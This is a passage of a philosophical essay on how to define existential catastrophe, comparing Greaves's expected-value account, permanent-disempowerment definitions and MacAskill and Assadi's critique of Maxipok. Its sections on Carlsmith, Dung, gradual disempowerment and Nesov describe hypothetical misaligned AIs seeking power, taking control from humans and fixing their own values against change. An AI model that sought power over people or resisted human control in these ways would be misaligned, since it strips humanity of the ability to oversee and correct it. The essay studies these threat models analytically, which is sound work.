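The left-hand side is the expected loss from C, and the bracket on the right is the loss from extinction. C must therefore be more than α times as bad as extinction. Greaves suggests 90 percent for α but thinks 50 percent would also be reasonable. In the escape-hatch example, the loss from the takeover is 68.11 and the loss from extinction would be 70.1, so the takeover exceeds either threshold.

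The comparison with extinction matters when some value doesn't depend on humanity. Suppose that distant aliens lead happy lives worth 1,000 whatever happens on Earth. Every future is worth 1,000 more, and the takeover reduces the total from 1,070.1 to 1,001.99, a fall of 6 percent. Greaves's formula still gives 97 percent, because the aliens' 1,000 cancels out. If the aliens would move into whatever galaxies humanity left empty, however, losing humanity would reduce the total by less. *Are existential risks just about humanity?* makes a similar point about Ord's definition: how bad an existential catastrophe is depends partly on what other moral agents would do with humanity's part of the universe.

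The formula fails for people who expect the future to be bad. Suppose someone expects so much suffering that the future has an expected value of −10, compared with 0 for extinction. The right-hand side is then negative. An event that changes nothing, such as a sneeze, makes the left-hand side zero and so satisfies the inequality. Greaves accepts that extinction is a useful benchmark only if early extinction would be enormously bad, and she leaves open what to use otherwise.

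### Finding out about a catastrophe

Whether something is a risk can depend on what people know. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because nobody could be sure at the time and people have to act on the knowledge they have. Whether a catastrophe has already happened, however, should not depend on whether anyone has noticed it.

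Catastrophes cannot always be identified as the events that make people's expectations collapse. Extinction leaves nobody to have expectations. The method also fails in a case that Greaves calls "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world, life becomes grim for most people, and a resistance movement forms. People reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes, but powerful AI has made it permanent, and only its inner circle knows. If everyone else found out, their expectations would collapse on the day of the discovery, although the disaster happened at the takeover.

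Greaves therefore needs a way to adjust the probabilities for an event without waiting for anyone to observe it. The usual method is conditioning, in which one supposes that the event has happened and works out what else one would then have reason to believe. Say the initial evidence gives a 10 percent chance that the regime is permanent, in which case the future is worth 1, and a 90 percent chance that people will win a future worth 100. The expected value is 90.1. Conditional on people discovering conclusive proof that the regime is permanent, it is 1. Conditioning would therefore count the discovery as an existential catastrophe, although it is only evidence of one.

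The alternative is called imaging. Someone who conditions on a smoke alarm's ringing concludes that there is probably a fire. Someone who images on it instead considers what would happen if the alarm rang, holding fixed everything the ringing does not cause. Alarms do not cause fires, so the probability of a fire stays the same. In general, imaging takes the probability of each possible world in which an event does not happen and moves it to the worlds that would have resulted if it had.

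In the secret lock-in case, the 90 percent probability of a beatable regime moves to worlds where the regime is still beatable but people have found convincing, misleading evidence that it is not. The other 10 percent moves to worlds where the evidence is correct. The expected value stays at 90.1, so the discovery causes no loss. If the bad news made the resistance give up, the discovery would do harm, and imaging would include that harm. The takeover lowers the expected value under imaging because it causes the tyranny. Greaves takes the method from the literature on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choices that indicate good fortune without causing it.

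Greaves does not think it matters much in practice whether discovering bad news counts as a catastrophe. In a LessWrong discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report, *existential risk and existential hope definitions*, a participant worried that if it did, people should avoid looking into existential risks. But according to Greaves, there is plausibly no way to make bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. She still finds it more natural to say that the discovery is not a catastrophe.

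Cotton-Barratt and Ord wanted the same verdict and tried to reach it by using objective probabilities, which do not depend on what anyone believes. A critic in the discussion asked where such probabilities come from. One of the authors suggested something like an average of the judgements of many hypothetical observers, and the critic replied that this was garbage in, garbage out. The author then proposed imagining one outside observer who is well but not perfectly informed.

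Greaves takes objective chances more seriously than the critic did. Even if the laws of physics already settle how a fair coin will land, it still has an even chance of landing heads in some useful sense. A dictatorship might have a chance of falling in the same sense. But biology, psychology and the social sciences describe the world at different levels and may give different chances, so one would have to say which level counts. She prefers what she calls evidential probabilities, roughly those the available evidence supports, whether or not anyone has worked them out.

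Her choice also has a problem. Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known about it since. By 2023 the evidence includes the takeover, so adjusting for it changes nothing, and the takeover no longer seems to qualify as an existential catastrophe. The obvious fix is to use the evidence from just before the takeover.

### Hindsight and permanence

Another way to avoid these puzzles would be to count the value humanity actually loses instead of the expected loss. The takeover with an escape hatch would then have a 99 percent chance of being an existential catastrophe, and people would have to wait to find out whether it was one. Greaves thinks this definition is reasonable, but it can give strange results. Helping somebody across a road can slightly change who is later born. If one of those people takes over the world a century later and rules it permanently, the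 help caused the loss of most of the future's value, so it counts as an existential catastrophe.

This would not be a reason to stop helping people, since refusing to help could just as easily have led to disaster. If the result still seems wrong, one might require the harm to be part of the event itself, as drownings are part of a tsunami. But that would also exclude extinction and tyranny, which are existential catastrophes mostly because of the loss that follows. One might instead count only losses that people could have predicted, but that is close to using expected value.

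Greaves's preferred definition also requires permanence. An existential catastrophe causes "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". She supports this requirement with an admittedly unrealistic case. A powerful sadist creates and tortures a vast number of people this century, more than anyone would expect to live after 2200. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. This could be as bad as extinction, but the definition excludes it because the harm would end. Excluding it keeps attention on the cases that people fear.

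The permanence condition works better if it also depends on what people can expect. On the day of the escape-hatch takeover, people can expect life to be much worse at every later date, even allowing for the 1 percent chance of escape. If "permanent" means that humanity never in fact recovers, nobody can classify the takeover until history is over, which was the problem with Bostrom's wording.

Arepo would drop the idea of an unrecoverable state, because the chance of recovery is always a matter of degree and, on some assumptions, humanity's prospects are already poor enough to count as unrecoverable. Arepo also cites Ord's remark that dystopias must eventually end, and are then more likely to give way to extinction or collapse than to a good future. Most of the loss would therefore come from humanity dying out before spreading beyond Earth. This is a fair point about a regime confined to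 one planet, but Arepo concedes that it does not apply to a totalitarian government that rules the universe until its heat death.

### Whose values, and how drastic?

The LessWrong critic mainly objected that the expected-value definition "just transfers all the burden onto the word 'value'". The critic suggested that for Christians, irrefutable proof that Jesus was a hoax would be an existential catastrophe.

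Greaves's version can handle this example, because a proof that there is no heaven would only reveal something that was already true. But the complaint still holds, and Bostrom had already given a better example of it. Suppose it is very important that as many people alive today as possible get to become posthuman. A smooth transition to a fully developed posthuman society eighty years from now would then be an existential disaster, because almost all of them would have died by that time. Someone who cared equally about future people could see the same outcome as a great success.

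One of the report's authors replied that what counts as a catastrophe ought to depend on one's moral framework, and that the definition is not tied to any particular one. Linch (2021), in *How would you define "existential risk?"*, called Bostrom's definition "more than a bit vague" and invited better ones. One reply defended Ord in the same way, comparing his wording to a "pointer" to whatever moral theories people find credible. Ord's wording leaves open, for instance, whether staying on Earth forever would be an existential catastrophe.

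This is a good answer for someone deciding what to do, who has to use some set of values anyway, but it is less useful to someone trying to understand a public warning. If a researcher gives AI a 20 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, listeners can't tell what the researcher expects to happen unless they also know the researcher's ethics.

It is hard to define existential risk without relying on values. One participant in the LessWrong discussion mentioned a proposal to define it by the number of options humanity loses, but suspected that an objective count of options would amount to a count of particles and energy, which is not what anyone cares about. Greaves suggests that scientists who want to avoid moral language could study specific events, such as an AI-enabled lock-in, without grouping them under a more general term.

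"Drastic" is vague in a different way, since people who agree about values can still set the threshold differently. *Is this like the world had a 3% chance of ending* proposed counting anything that permanently reduces humanity's potential to below 90 percent of an optimal future. Ord leaves the threshold vague but requires that most of humanity's potential be gone and very little remain. The numbers from the escape-hatch example show how much the choice of threshold matters.

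| Event | Expected value afterwards | Share lost | Counts at 50%? | Counts at 90%? | Counts at 99.999%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover with a 10% chance of escape | 10.9 | 84% | Yes | No | No |
| Takeover with a 1% chance of escape | 1.99 | 97% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Takeover with no escape | 1 | 98.6% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Extinction | 0 | 100% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the threshold is a 99.999 percent loss of value, even an inescapable dictatorship does not qualify as an existential catastrophe, and the broad definition becomes almost the same as the narrow one. On other assumptions about value, the same threshold excludes very little. For example, if value is proportional to the number of galaxies humanity settles, being confined to one galaxy out of four billion qualifies, because humanity has lost far more than 99.999 percent of the possible value.

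Greaves accepts this arbitrariness because, she argues, the concept of an existential catastrophe is itself vague, so a precise definition of it should have a vague or arbitrary number somewhere. The exact number would matter little if few disasters would destroy a middling share of the future, which may be true of asteroids but is less obviously true of AI, which might leave humans with a third or a tenth of the reachable universe. The threshold matters most to people who follow Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an "OK" outcome. Some philosophers would drop the threshold and measure how much value is lost.

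Another, less visible choice is what the percentage is a percentage of. Greaves, like Cotton-Barratt and Ord, starts from the future's present expected value. Oddly, this means that the more certain people are that humanity is doomed, the less value any further disaster can destroy. Suppose that before the takeover someone gave humanity a 95 percent chance of extinction and a 5 percent chance of a good future, for an expected value of 5. The takeover with a 1 percent chance of escape reduces that to 1.99, a loss of 60 percent, which no longer meets the 90 percent threshold.

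Measuring from the best possible future would avoid this, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that merely missing an enormous stroke of luck would then count as a catastrophe.

### The six outcomes under the broad definition

| Outcome | Loss of potential (Bostrom, Ord) | Loss of expected value (Greaves) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AIs kill every human | Yes, unless the AIs carry on something about as valuable | Same |
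| 2. AIs kill most people, and the rest recover | No | Yes, if recovery looked very unlikely at the time |
| 3. AIs rule for good, and humans live well in the solar system | Yes, if most of the value lay in the resources humans lose and the AIs make poor use of them | Same |
| 4. A human dictatorship lasts for good | Yes | Yes |
| 5. People freely become other minds or give way to them | Only if the new minds' future is worth far less | Same |
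| 6. Humanity stays near today's level until Earth becomes uninhabitable | Yes for Bostrom; for Ord, if humanity could have done far better | Only if some event brought it about |

The broad definition improves most clearly on the narrow one in the case of a dictatorship. If most people live badly and nobody can change the regime, nearly everyone who uses the broad definition will call it an existential catastrophe that began with the takeover, regardless of what eventually kills the last people.

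In the second outcome, people recovered, so humanity kept its potential. But if the survivors had only a 1 percent chance of rebuilding, the massacre destroyed nearly all of the future's expected value. On Greaves's account, it was then an existential catastrophe, and the recovery was a eucatastrophe. If the survivors were always likely to rebuild, neither term applies, even though billions of people died.

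People who agree about every fact can still disagree about how much humanity loses in Nesov's future, the third outcome. Someone who thinks a billion galaxies of happy people would be a billion times as good as one will say that humanity has lost almost everything, unless the AIs do something worthwhile with the rest of the universe. The loss is rather small to someone who thinks a safe, long and comfortable life for everyone in the solar system is most of what we could hope for. Both are applying the broad definition correctly, so it can't settle their disagreement.

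In the fifth outcome, consent does not directly affect whether the change is an existential catastrophe. Ord's world of machines that cannot feel is one even though people chose it. A change that produced flourishing new minds need not be one, as long as "humanity" can include them.

Arepo finds the treatment of the sixth outcome especially biased. If everyone came to believe that there is no moral reason to create additional happy people, they might live contentedly on Earth and never spread through the universe, and this change of mind would count as an existential catastrophe. Ord anticipates that this may sound strange, and compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child, who doesn't suffer at the time but may lose most of what life could have offered.

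The expected-value definition handles this case less well because it applies to events, and Greaves observes that never settling space is naturally described as a non-event. An irrevocable worldwide ban on leaving Earth could be an existential catastrophe if it made settlement much less likely, but a civilisation that never settled space, even without a ban, might lose just as much without any catastrophe.

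## Existential risk as permanent disempowerment

Judging how much potential humanity has lost requires a theory of what makes a future good. A definition based on control requires much less theory, because it depends only on who decides. Under this definition, an existential catastrophe happens when humanity permanently loses the ability to determine its own future, whether or not anyone dies. Extinction counts, and so does a world whose people are healthy and comfortable but can never again change its rules.

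### Why control might come first

Most well-known arguments that AI is dangerous are arguments that AIs will take power. What they would do with that power is a separate and harder question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the subject, expects AIs to kill everyone and frames his arguments around extinction. In *Levels of Doom*, Nesov points out that much of Yudkowsky's reasoning would still hold if some AIs cared about humanity just enough to preserve it. Showing that AIs would leave people alive therefore does not show that people would stay in charge.

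People also need control to recover anything else they lose. A society that governs itself badly can notice its mistakes and change course, but once AIs govern, everything depends on what the AIs want. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, applies this to extinction. People who want humanity to survive now make many of the important decisions, and that protection disappears if the decisions pass to AIs that don't care whether humanity survives. Someone who fears only extinction therefore has a reason to fear the loss of control that might come before it.

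In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) groups extinction and permanent disempowerment together as near-term catastrophes that humanity has to survive, and treats the quality of the future after that as a separate problem.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The most influential detailed argument of this kind comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks it into six claims about the period up to 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

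1. People will be able to build, at an acceptable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. The systems will make plans and will understand what they could gain by having power over people.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
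4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5 percent in April 2021 and at more than 10 percent a year later.

The fifth premise can be true without anyone dying. Carlsmith discusses weapons and attacks on food and water as ways an AI might take power, but he notes that it could also rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling people things they want.

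The sixth premise connects loss of control to the broad definition from the previous section. Carlsmith roughly follows Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, but invites readers to substitute their own. He doesn't define disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, so he has to argue that it would be one, and he says openly that people could doubt it. Someone who expects the AIs to create a good future will think that humanity's loss of power is much less bad. Carlsmith doubts that all sufficiently intelligent minds would come to want what is right, since an AI built to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became cleverer. He takes other grounds for optimism more seriously, including the possibility that the AIs would be conscious or would partly share human aims, but he doesn't pursue them.

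If existential catastrophe means permanent disempowerment, the sixth premise is true by definition. The argument then has one fewer step to defend, but its conclusion is only that humans will have lost control, with no claim about how bad that would be.

### Dung's shorter route

In *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, Leonard Dung also concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity, in this case by 2100. Dung argues that humanity will be able to build AI capable of this, and that somebody will build it because companies and countries compete and find it hard to coordinate. Dung expects some of this AI to be misaligned, since aligning it looks technically difficult and many different groups may build it. Because power is useful for almost any goal and people might otherwise interfere, Dung argues, some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity and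 will succeed.

The last step adds almost nothing, because Dung calls an AI "capable" of something only if it would succeed when it tried. The argument therefore depends on the first four steps. Since the conclusion follows from them, it must be at least as probable as all four being true together. For example, a reader who gives the first step 80 percent, and each later one 80 percent if the steps before it hold, must give the conclusion at least 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. The probability could be higher because the conclusion could also come true in other ways, such as a person deliberately releasing an AI that tries to take over.

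Dung considers humanity disempowered if it is permanently unable to determine its own future. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, whose survival depends on human goals that they have almost no influence over. Dung expects extinction, because killing everyone would be a simple way to prevent interference and would free up resources, and he thinks an AI that doesn't need human workers would have little reason to keep people alive. But his argument about disempowerment doesn't depend on this forecast.

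A critic commenting on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* complained that "disempowerment" was too vague, because it didn't distinguish a world where humans receive less than 1 percent of all income but are well off from a much worse one. Dung replied that he had mainly meant perpetual oppression or extinction, and agreed that somebody who expects AIs to compromise with humans should find the milder world far more likely. The exchange shows that the word can cover very different outcomes. Income is also a poor measure of control, since humans might have no say in the laws despite receiving half of all income, or might still write them while living on 1 percent of a gigantic economy.

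### Sudden and gradual routes

Carlsmith and Dung both describe AIs that seek power. Humans might also lose control without any AI seeking power, and the loss might be gradual.

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe. In the "decisive" way, an abrupt, large-scale event caused by a very powerful AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the "accumulative" way, harms such as disinformation, mass surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs gradually lead to collapse. People usually discuss these harms as social or ethical problems. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has said that his worries differ from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh argues that this separation is too sharp, because the harms Gebru studies could be early stages of the catastrophe Hinton fears.

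Kasirzadeh's accumulative route still ends in a collapse. In 2025, Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and others described another slow route, which they called gradual disempowerment, in which nothing has to collapse and the economy may boom throughout.

The argument starts from the view that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote, complain and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot function without people. A state needs workers to tax and officials to carry out its orders, so it has some reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content even when they can't vote it out. Cultures have also needed their members to stay alive and productive, since a culture that ruined them would not have lasted. If AIs can do nearly everything better and more cheaply, institutions no longer depend on people in this way. *The Risk of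 Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes the central claim, that human influence will shrink because there will be "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions", from work and decision-making to art and companionship.

The changes could reinforce one another. A government that gets its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, who then find it harder to get laws passed to protect their share of the economy. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud argued that people could lose control of the future this way even if every AI faithfully did what its operators asked.

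*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises several objections to this. People who no longer earn wages could still own the companies and machines and receive the income from them. Even if AIs earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50 percent and give the money to people. AIs might produce most films and books, but humans with money would still decide which ones to pay for. It is also hard to see how the few dozen people at the top of the leading governments and AI companies would all lose power if their AIs were aligned. They could ask a truthful superintelligent adviser where things were heading and coordinate to stop it.

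These objections are good, but they give much stronger reasons to expect owners and rulers to keep their power than to expect everyone else to keep theirs. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts this and concludes that the more likely result is an extreme concentration of power among humans. It rates the loss of power by all humans in a world that has solved alignment as roughly ten times less likely than either such a concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

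It also offers a version of the gradual route that its author found more convincing than expected. In this scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and their AIs don't seek power but don't quite serve human interests either. Those who give their AIs the most freedom get ahead and adopt beliefs that justify doing so. They come to think it only fair that AIs spend resources on their own projects, and they prefer AIs that reassure them to AIs that warn them. People who object use AI less and so control less of the economy each year. Humanity's share of the economy shrinks even though each person is trying to increase their own.

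Another objection is that a slow problem gives people time to study it and respond, with help from AI. This is true of most slow problems, but in gradual disempowerment people lose the ability to respond. By the time the danger is clear, the institutions they would need may no longer act on their wishes.

Sienicki and Sienicki ask for separate evidence of extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment because the routes to them differ so much. Evidence that institutions no longer respond to people, for example, does little to show whether anyone will die. The three outcomes can also occur together. Humans could rebuild their cities after a collapse and still live permanently under AI control.

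### What humans could keep

"Disempowerment" covers both slavery and a pleasant life in which others make the big decisions. Bales separates three kinds. Domination means that AIs have illegitimate power over people. Power over someone can also be harmless, as when a good basketball coach tells the players what to do with their consent and for their benefit. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they cannot get food and shelter or form friendships. Disenfranchisement means that humanity has lost its influence over where civilisation goes, which could happen even if people's daily lives remained excellent. Bales also argues that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AIs to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

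One can also compare futures by what humans keep. *Levels of Doom* has three levels: eutopia (Nesov's word for a future that is good for humanity), disempowerment and extinction. Disempowerment covers a very wide range of outcomes, and the table divides it further.

| Future | Resources | Freedom to run their own affairs | Freedom to grow into more capable beings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eutopia | Enough to keep growing | Yes | Yes, with no fixed limit |
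| Self-governing reserve | One solar system | Yes | Only as far as its matter allows |
| Managed reserve | One solar system | No | Only as the AIs permit |
| Subjugation | Whatever the AIs allow | No | No |
| Extinction | None | No | No |

Nesov sets a very high bar for eutopia. People must be able to move their minds onto faster hardware, make backups and run several copies of themselves if they wish, and nobody should die of old age or disease against their will. A future in which AIs let a few people become more powerful but only in ornamental roles would not qualify. These freedoms don't guarantee that a person will grow into something great. Nesov compares the chance of doing so to the chance of world-class success today, which is open to people but hard to achieve.

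The definition leaves unclear whether people can be disempowered without AI rulers. Suppose civilisation collapses permanently, leaving a few million free farmers. They govern their villages as they please, but can do nothing about disease, drought or the long-run future. They are disempowered if the term only means being unable to shape their future, but not if it requires a ruler. Sienicki and Sienicki avoid the problem by treating such a collapse as a separate endpoint.

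### One solar system

Nesov argues that even a comfortable reserve for humanity would count as an existential catastrophe because it would be so small. If a typical galaxy has a hundred billion stars, four billion galaxies contain about 400 billion billion stars, and humanity would have one of them.

This could matter even to someone who expects never to leave Earth. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* explains that a mature superintelligence would already have every possible technology. From then on, only matter, the speed of light and the expansion of the universe would limit what anyone could do. A mind spread over several stars, for example, would have to wait years for messages to pass between its parts. A given amount of matter can perform only so much computation, and only so much matter will fit around one star, so people in the solar system could never catch up with the AIs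 outside. In the far future, long after the stars have gone out, they would also run short of resources sooner and have to shrink or stop.

Nesov thinks that humanity could avoid this loss by waiting. Aliens, if there are any, are very far away and could not take most of the reachable universe soon. The only nearby rivals would be ones that humans had built. If humanity spent a thousand years learning to build them safely before doing so, it could still settle nearly all of those galaxies. Such a delay would be a serious setback for people alive today, some of whom hope that AI will cure their diseases or greatly extend their lives. Nesov replies that this objection puts the present generation ahead of the whole future of humanity.

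It is unclear, though, whether the reserve is bad because humans have so little or because they had no say in it. AIs might give humanity a billion galaxies but keep a veto over every decision made there. Or humanity might control the whole reachable universe and decide, after long thought, that one solar system was enough. If existential catastrophe is defined by loss of control, only the first case counts, although humans have far less in the second. On this definition, the reserve is a catastrophe because AIs fixed its size and humans can never renegotiate it, not because it is small.

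In a discussion on LessWrong, one participant replied to Nesov that people judge the future from where they stand now, and nobody has those galaxies today. Nesov answered that humanity's present position includes a claim to them, since no other intelligent species is known to want them. Another participant pointed out that humanity might never settle them, because debris in orbit could block the way to space or people might find the journey too expensive. That participant thought it would be odd to call a flourishing civilisation doomed because it had stayed on Earth.

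This last point seems right, but it mainly counts against measuring the loss in galaxies. A family that never meant to sell its house still loses something if a stranger takes ownership of it and lets them stay as guests. Even if they are comfortable and have no plans for the house, they would still have reason to object.

The other common reply is that most people have very little power already. An ordinary citizen cannot stop a war or redirect an economy, and may still be quite happy. *Levels of Doom* observes that many people feel disempowered but fine, so they see little difference between disempowerment and eutopia.

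For one person's daily life, the difference might indeed be small. But people with no power individually can have power together, and groups without votes or property have won both in the past, partly because their rulers needed their work or feared their numbers. Humans would have no such leverage over AIs that needed nothing from them and had no reason to fear them. The reply also works better if the definition requires that humans in general have a say, since many people already lack one and have less to lose. It works less well if the definition requires only that some humans steer civilisation, since AI rule would then be a complete change for the species, though a peasant under a dictator might hardly notice it.

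### What would make it permanent

People often lose control temporarily, for instance in wars and under occupation. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even a very low estimated chance of regaining it is only a forecast. To call the loss permanent, one has to explain what would prevent recovery, as with a collapse.

Human rulers would find it difficult to make disempowerment permanent, because they die, quarrel and make mistakes. AIs might be better at it. Nesov argues that a civilisation of competent AIs could stop its own values from drifting, in which case its attitude to humanity would stay the same indefinitely. Humans could not outgrow the AI civilisation either, because they would lack the matter to do so.

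But the arrangement might be less stable than this suggests. A commenter under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argued that it works only if how much AIs care about humans falls within a narrow range. AIs that cared slightly less would use the resources for something else, and humanity would die out, while AIs that cared slightly more would give human opinions some real weight. Carlsmith considers another intermediate outcome, in which humans fail to defeat a misaligned AI and agree to share power with it. He doubts that this would last, because an AI with long-term goals would keep trying to increase its share.

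Another question is whether disempowerment requires AIs to use their power or only to have it. If AI guardians could overrule any human decision but never did, Dung would not count this as disempowerment, because he requires AIs to exert their power over people's lives. Bales reports another tradition in political philosophy, on which the mere ability to interfere can be a form of domination, as it is for a slave with a kind master.

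The stricter view, though attractive, may count nearly every future with superintelligence as a catastrophe. Nesov expects that if humanity survives, it will live under some kind of superintelligent governance, even if people completely solve the alignment problem. Such a system could presumably overpower humans. A definition that counts even this best case as a catastrophe is useless, so defenders of the stricter view need another test. One candidate is whether the system changes course when people, after careful thought, tell it to. A superintelligence that does so would count as a success for humanity even if nobody could physically stop it, while one that ignores people would count as a failure even if it treats them well.

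### A willing handover

Carlsmith restricts his sixth premise to disempowerment that humans did not intend. He doesn't think humans have a deep right to rule over AIs. Some AIs may be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake, and they may have a just claim to political rights. Sharing power with them could be right. But he wants humanity to choose this "on purpose, with full knowledge", and people don't yet know how to tell which AIs would deserve such treatment.

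*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, arguing that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to aligned AIs that are better at making them. It suggests that future people may see human decision-makers as we would see a ten-year-old in charge of a country. The comparison is fair, but children grow up and take charge of their own lives. A handover would resemble a guardianship if people could later reverse it, but would otherwise leave them permanently in the position of children.

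Many handovers would also be less voluntary than they looked, because people may agree to each small step, such as letting an AI draft laws, without ever agreeing to the combined result. *On visions of a good future for humanity* describes a scenario in which a loss of control starts as partial and voluntary, then suddenly becomes permanent and coercive.

The hardest case is a handover of power to AIs that is informed, unanimous and irrevocable. Carlsmith's wording would not count it as an existential catastrophe. But like a vote to abolish voting, it would deprive people born later of their say without their agreement. People who object to disempowerment mainly because it is permanent should therefore object to this handover too, though those who object mainly to AIs imposing it need not.

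### Verdicts on the six outcomes

The verdicts depend on whether it is enough that some humans steer the future or whether people in general must have a say.

| Outcome | If some humans must steer | If people in general must have a say |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AIs kill every human | Existential catastrophe | Existential catastrophe |
| 2. AIs kill most people, and the rest recover | No | No |
| 3. AIs rule for good, and humans live well in the solar system | Existential catastrophe | Existential catastrophe |
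| 4. A human dictatorship lasts for good | No | Existential catastrophe |
| 5. People freely become other minds or give way to them | No, if they knew what they were choosing | Same, though a strict version also requires that they could reverse it |
| 6. Humanity stays near today's level until Earth becomes uninhabitable | No | No, unless an irrevocable decision binds later generations |

The first outcome counts even if the AIs have experiences or use the universe well, because humans have still lost control. The second doesn't count because the survivors regain control, even though billions died and recovery looked unlikely at the time.

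The third outcome is an existential catastrophe even for someone who doesn't value distant galaxies, because humans live permanently on terms they cannot change. A defender of the reserve could reply that people who run all their own affairs and want nothing beyond the solar system do decide their own future, or at least the part they care about.

The dictatorship is a more awkward case because Bales's disenfranchisement concerns the influence of humans as a species, and a single human dictator's whims are a form of human influence. On that reading, a regime that tortures its subjects for a million years is not an existential catastrophe, but rule by a gentle AI that looks after everyone is. Few people would accept this. Requiring that people in general have a say would avoid this result, but it brings in a political ideal that much of humanity has never lived under and leaves open how large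 a say is enough.

Whether the fifth outcome counts as disempowerment depends on what people knew. It would count if humans had wrongly believed that their replacements, Ord's machines that cannot feel, were conscious. But if people fully understood that nobody would be left to experience anything, and chose it anyway, they stayed in control to the end. Under the broad definition, that choice would still be one of the worst things that could happen, while a definition based purely on control would not count it as a catastrophe.

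For a similar reason, the sixth outcome does not count as disempowerment. If humanity could settle other worlds but each generation decides not to, it still has the power to do so. If one generation makes the decision irrevocable, for example by building a system that destroys every spacecraft, its descendants lose a choice they might have wanted. Nobody has taken over, and people may still decide every other question for themselves. Whether this is disempowerment therefore depends on how much of the future they must be able to decide.

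## Loss of value as a matter of degree

Each definition so far separates existential catastrophes from everything less serious. Some philosophers doubt that any such line captures what matters. Futures may differ in value by small steps, and a modest loss that lasts for ever could outweigh a small chance of losing everything. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) make the fullest case for this view in *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought.

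### Maxipok

MacAskill and Assadi argue against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that anyone acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule widened his 2003 advice that utilitarians who want the greatest total well-being should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". Maxipok treats all OK outcomes alike, so if only a loss of 90 percent or more counts as a catastrophe, it ranks a future that keeps half its value equally with one that keeps all of it.

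Beckstead (2013) raised an early objection in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*. He agreed that what matters most is how our actions affect the far future, but denied that preventing existential catastrophes must be the best way to improve it. He used the term "trajectory change" for any lasting shift in the way the world develops. Preventing extinction would be an extreme example. The writing of the US Constitution is a smaller one, because the men who wrote it could easily have written something else and it is now hard to alter. Edison's light bulb doesn't qualify, because somebody else would soon have invented one. A smaller problem can be the better one to work on if it is easier to solve or has fewer people working on it, even though preventing extinction would do more good than improving social norms so that the future goes a millionth better.

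In an e-mail reply that Beckstead published, Bostrom wrote that one can always make a principle safer by weakening it, but that a philosopher who weakens it all the way to "maximize expected good" has "achieved perfect sterility". He also pointed out that getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state already counts as an existential catastrophe. But he conceded that his concept is most useful if likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If they are spread evenly between the two, one needs "a more complicated calculation".

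### The world-government case

MacAskill and Assadi give an example in which Maxipok goes wrong. In it, advanced bioweapons have made it possible for small terrorist groups to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would eliminate the 1 percent risk of extinction from such an attack this century. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5 percent less valuable at every future time.

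Let a good future be worth 100 and extinction 0. The expected value of the future is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without the world government and 95 with it. The government lowers expected value by 4, yet Maxipok implies that we should choose it, because it lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe and a 5 percent loss is much too small to count as one.

MacAskill and Assadi use a formula to separate the two effects. They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which one simply wastes the time or money in question. Write P for the probability that no existential catastrophe happens, and K for the expected value of the future if none does. The action then changes expected value by

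(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

The first term is the action's "existential impact", which comes from making a catastrophe more or less likely. The second is its "trajectory impact", which comes from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe. For the world government, the existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. A government that made the future 5 percent less valuable would be worth having only if the risk it removed were above 5 percent.

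Whether maxipok is mistaken here depends on what kind of loss the 5 percent is. Suppose the world government instead had a 5 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny worth nothing, and otherwise did no harm.

| Choice | Chance of avoiding existential catastrophe | Value of the future if avoided | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 99% | 100 | 99 |
| World government that makes every future 5% worse | 100% | 95 | 95 |
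| World government with a 5% chance of a worthless tyranny | 95% | 100 | 95 |

The two world governments are equally bad in expectation, but following Maxipok would mean correctly rejecting the one that might become a tyranny while approving the one that makes every future worse. The rule works for risks of near-total ruin but not for a certain, partial decline.

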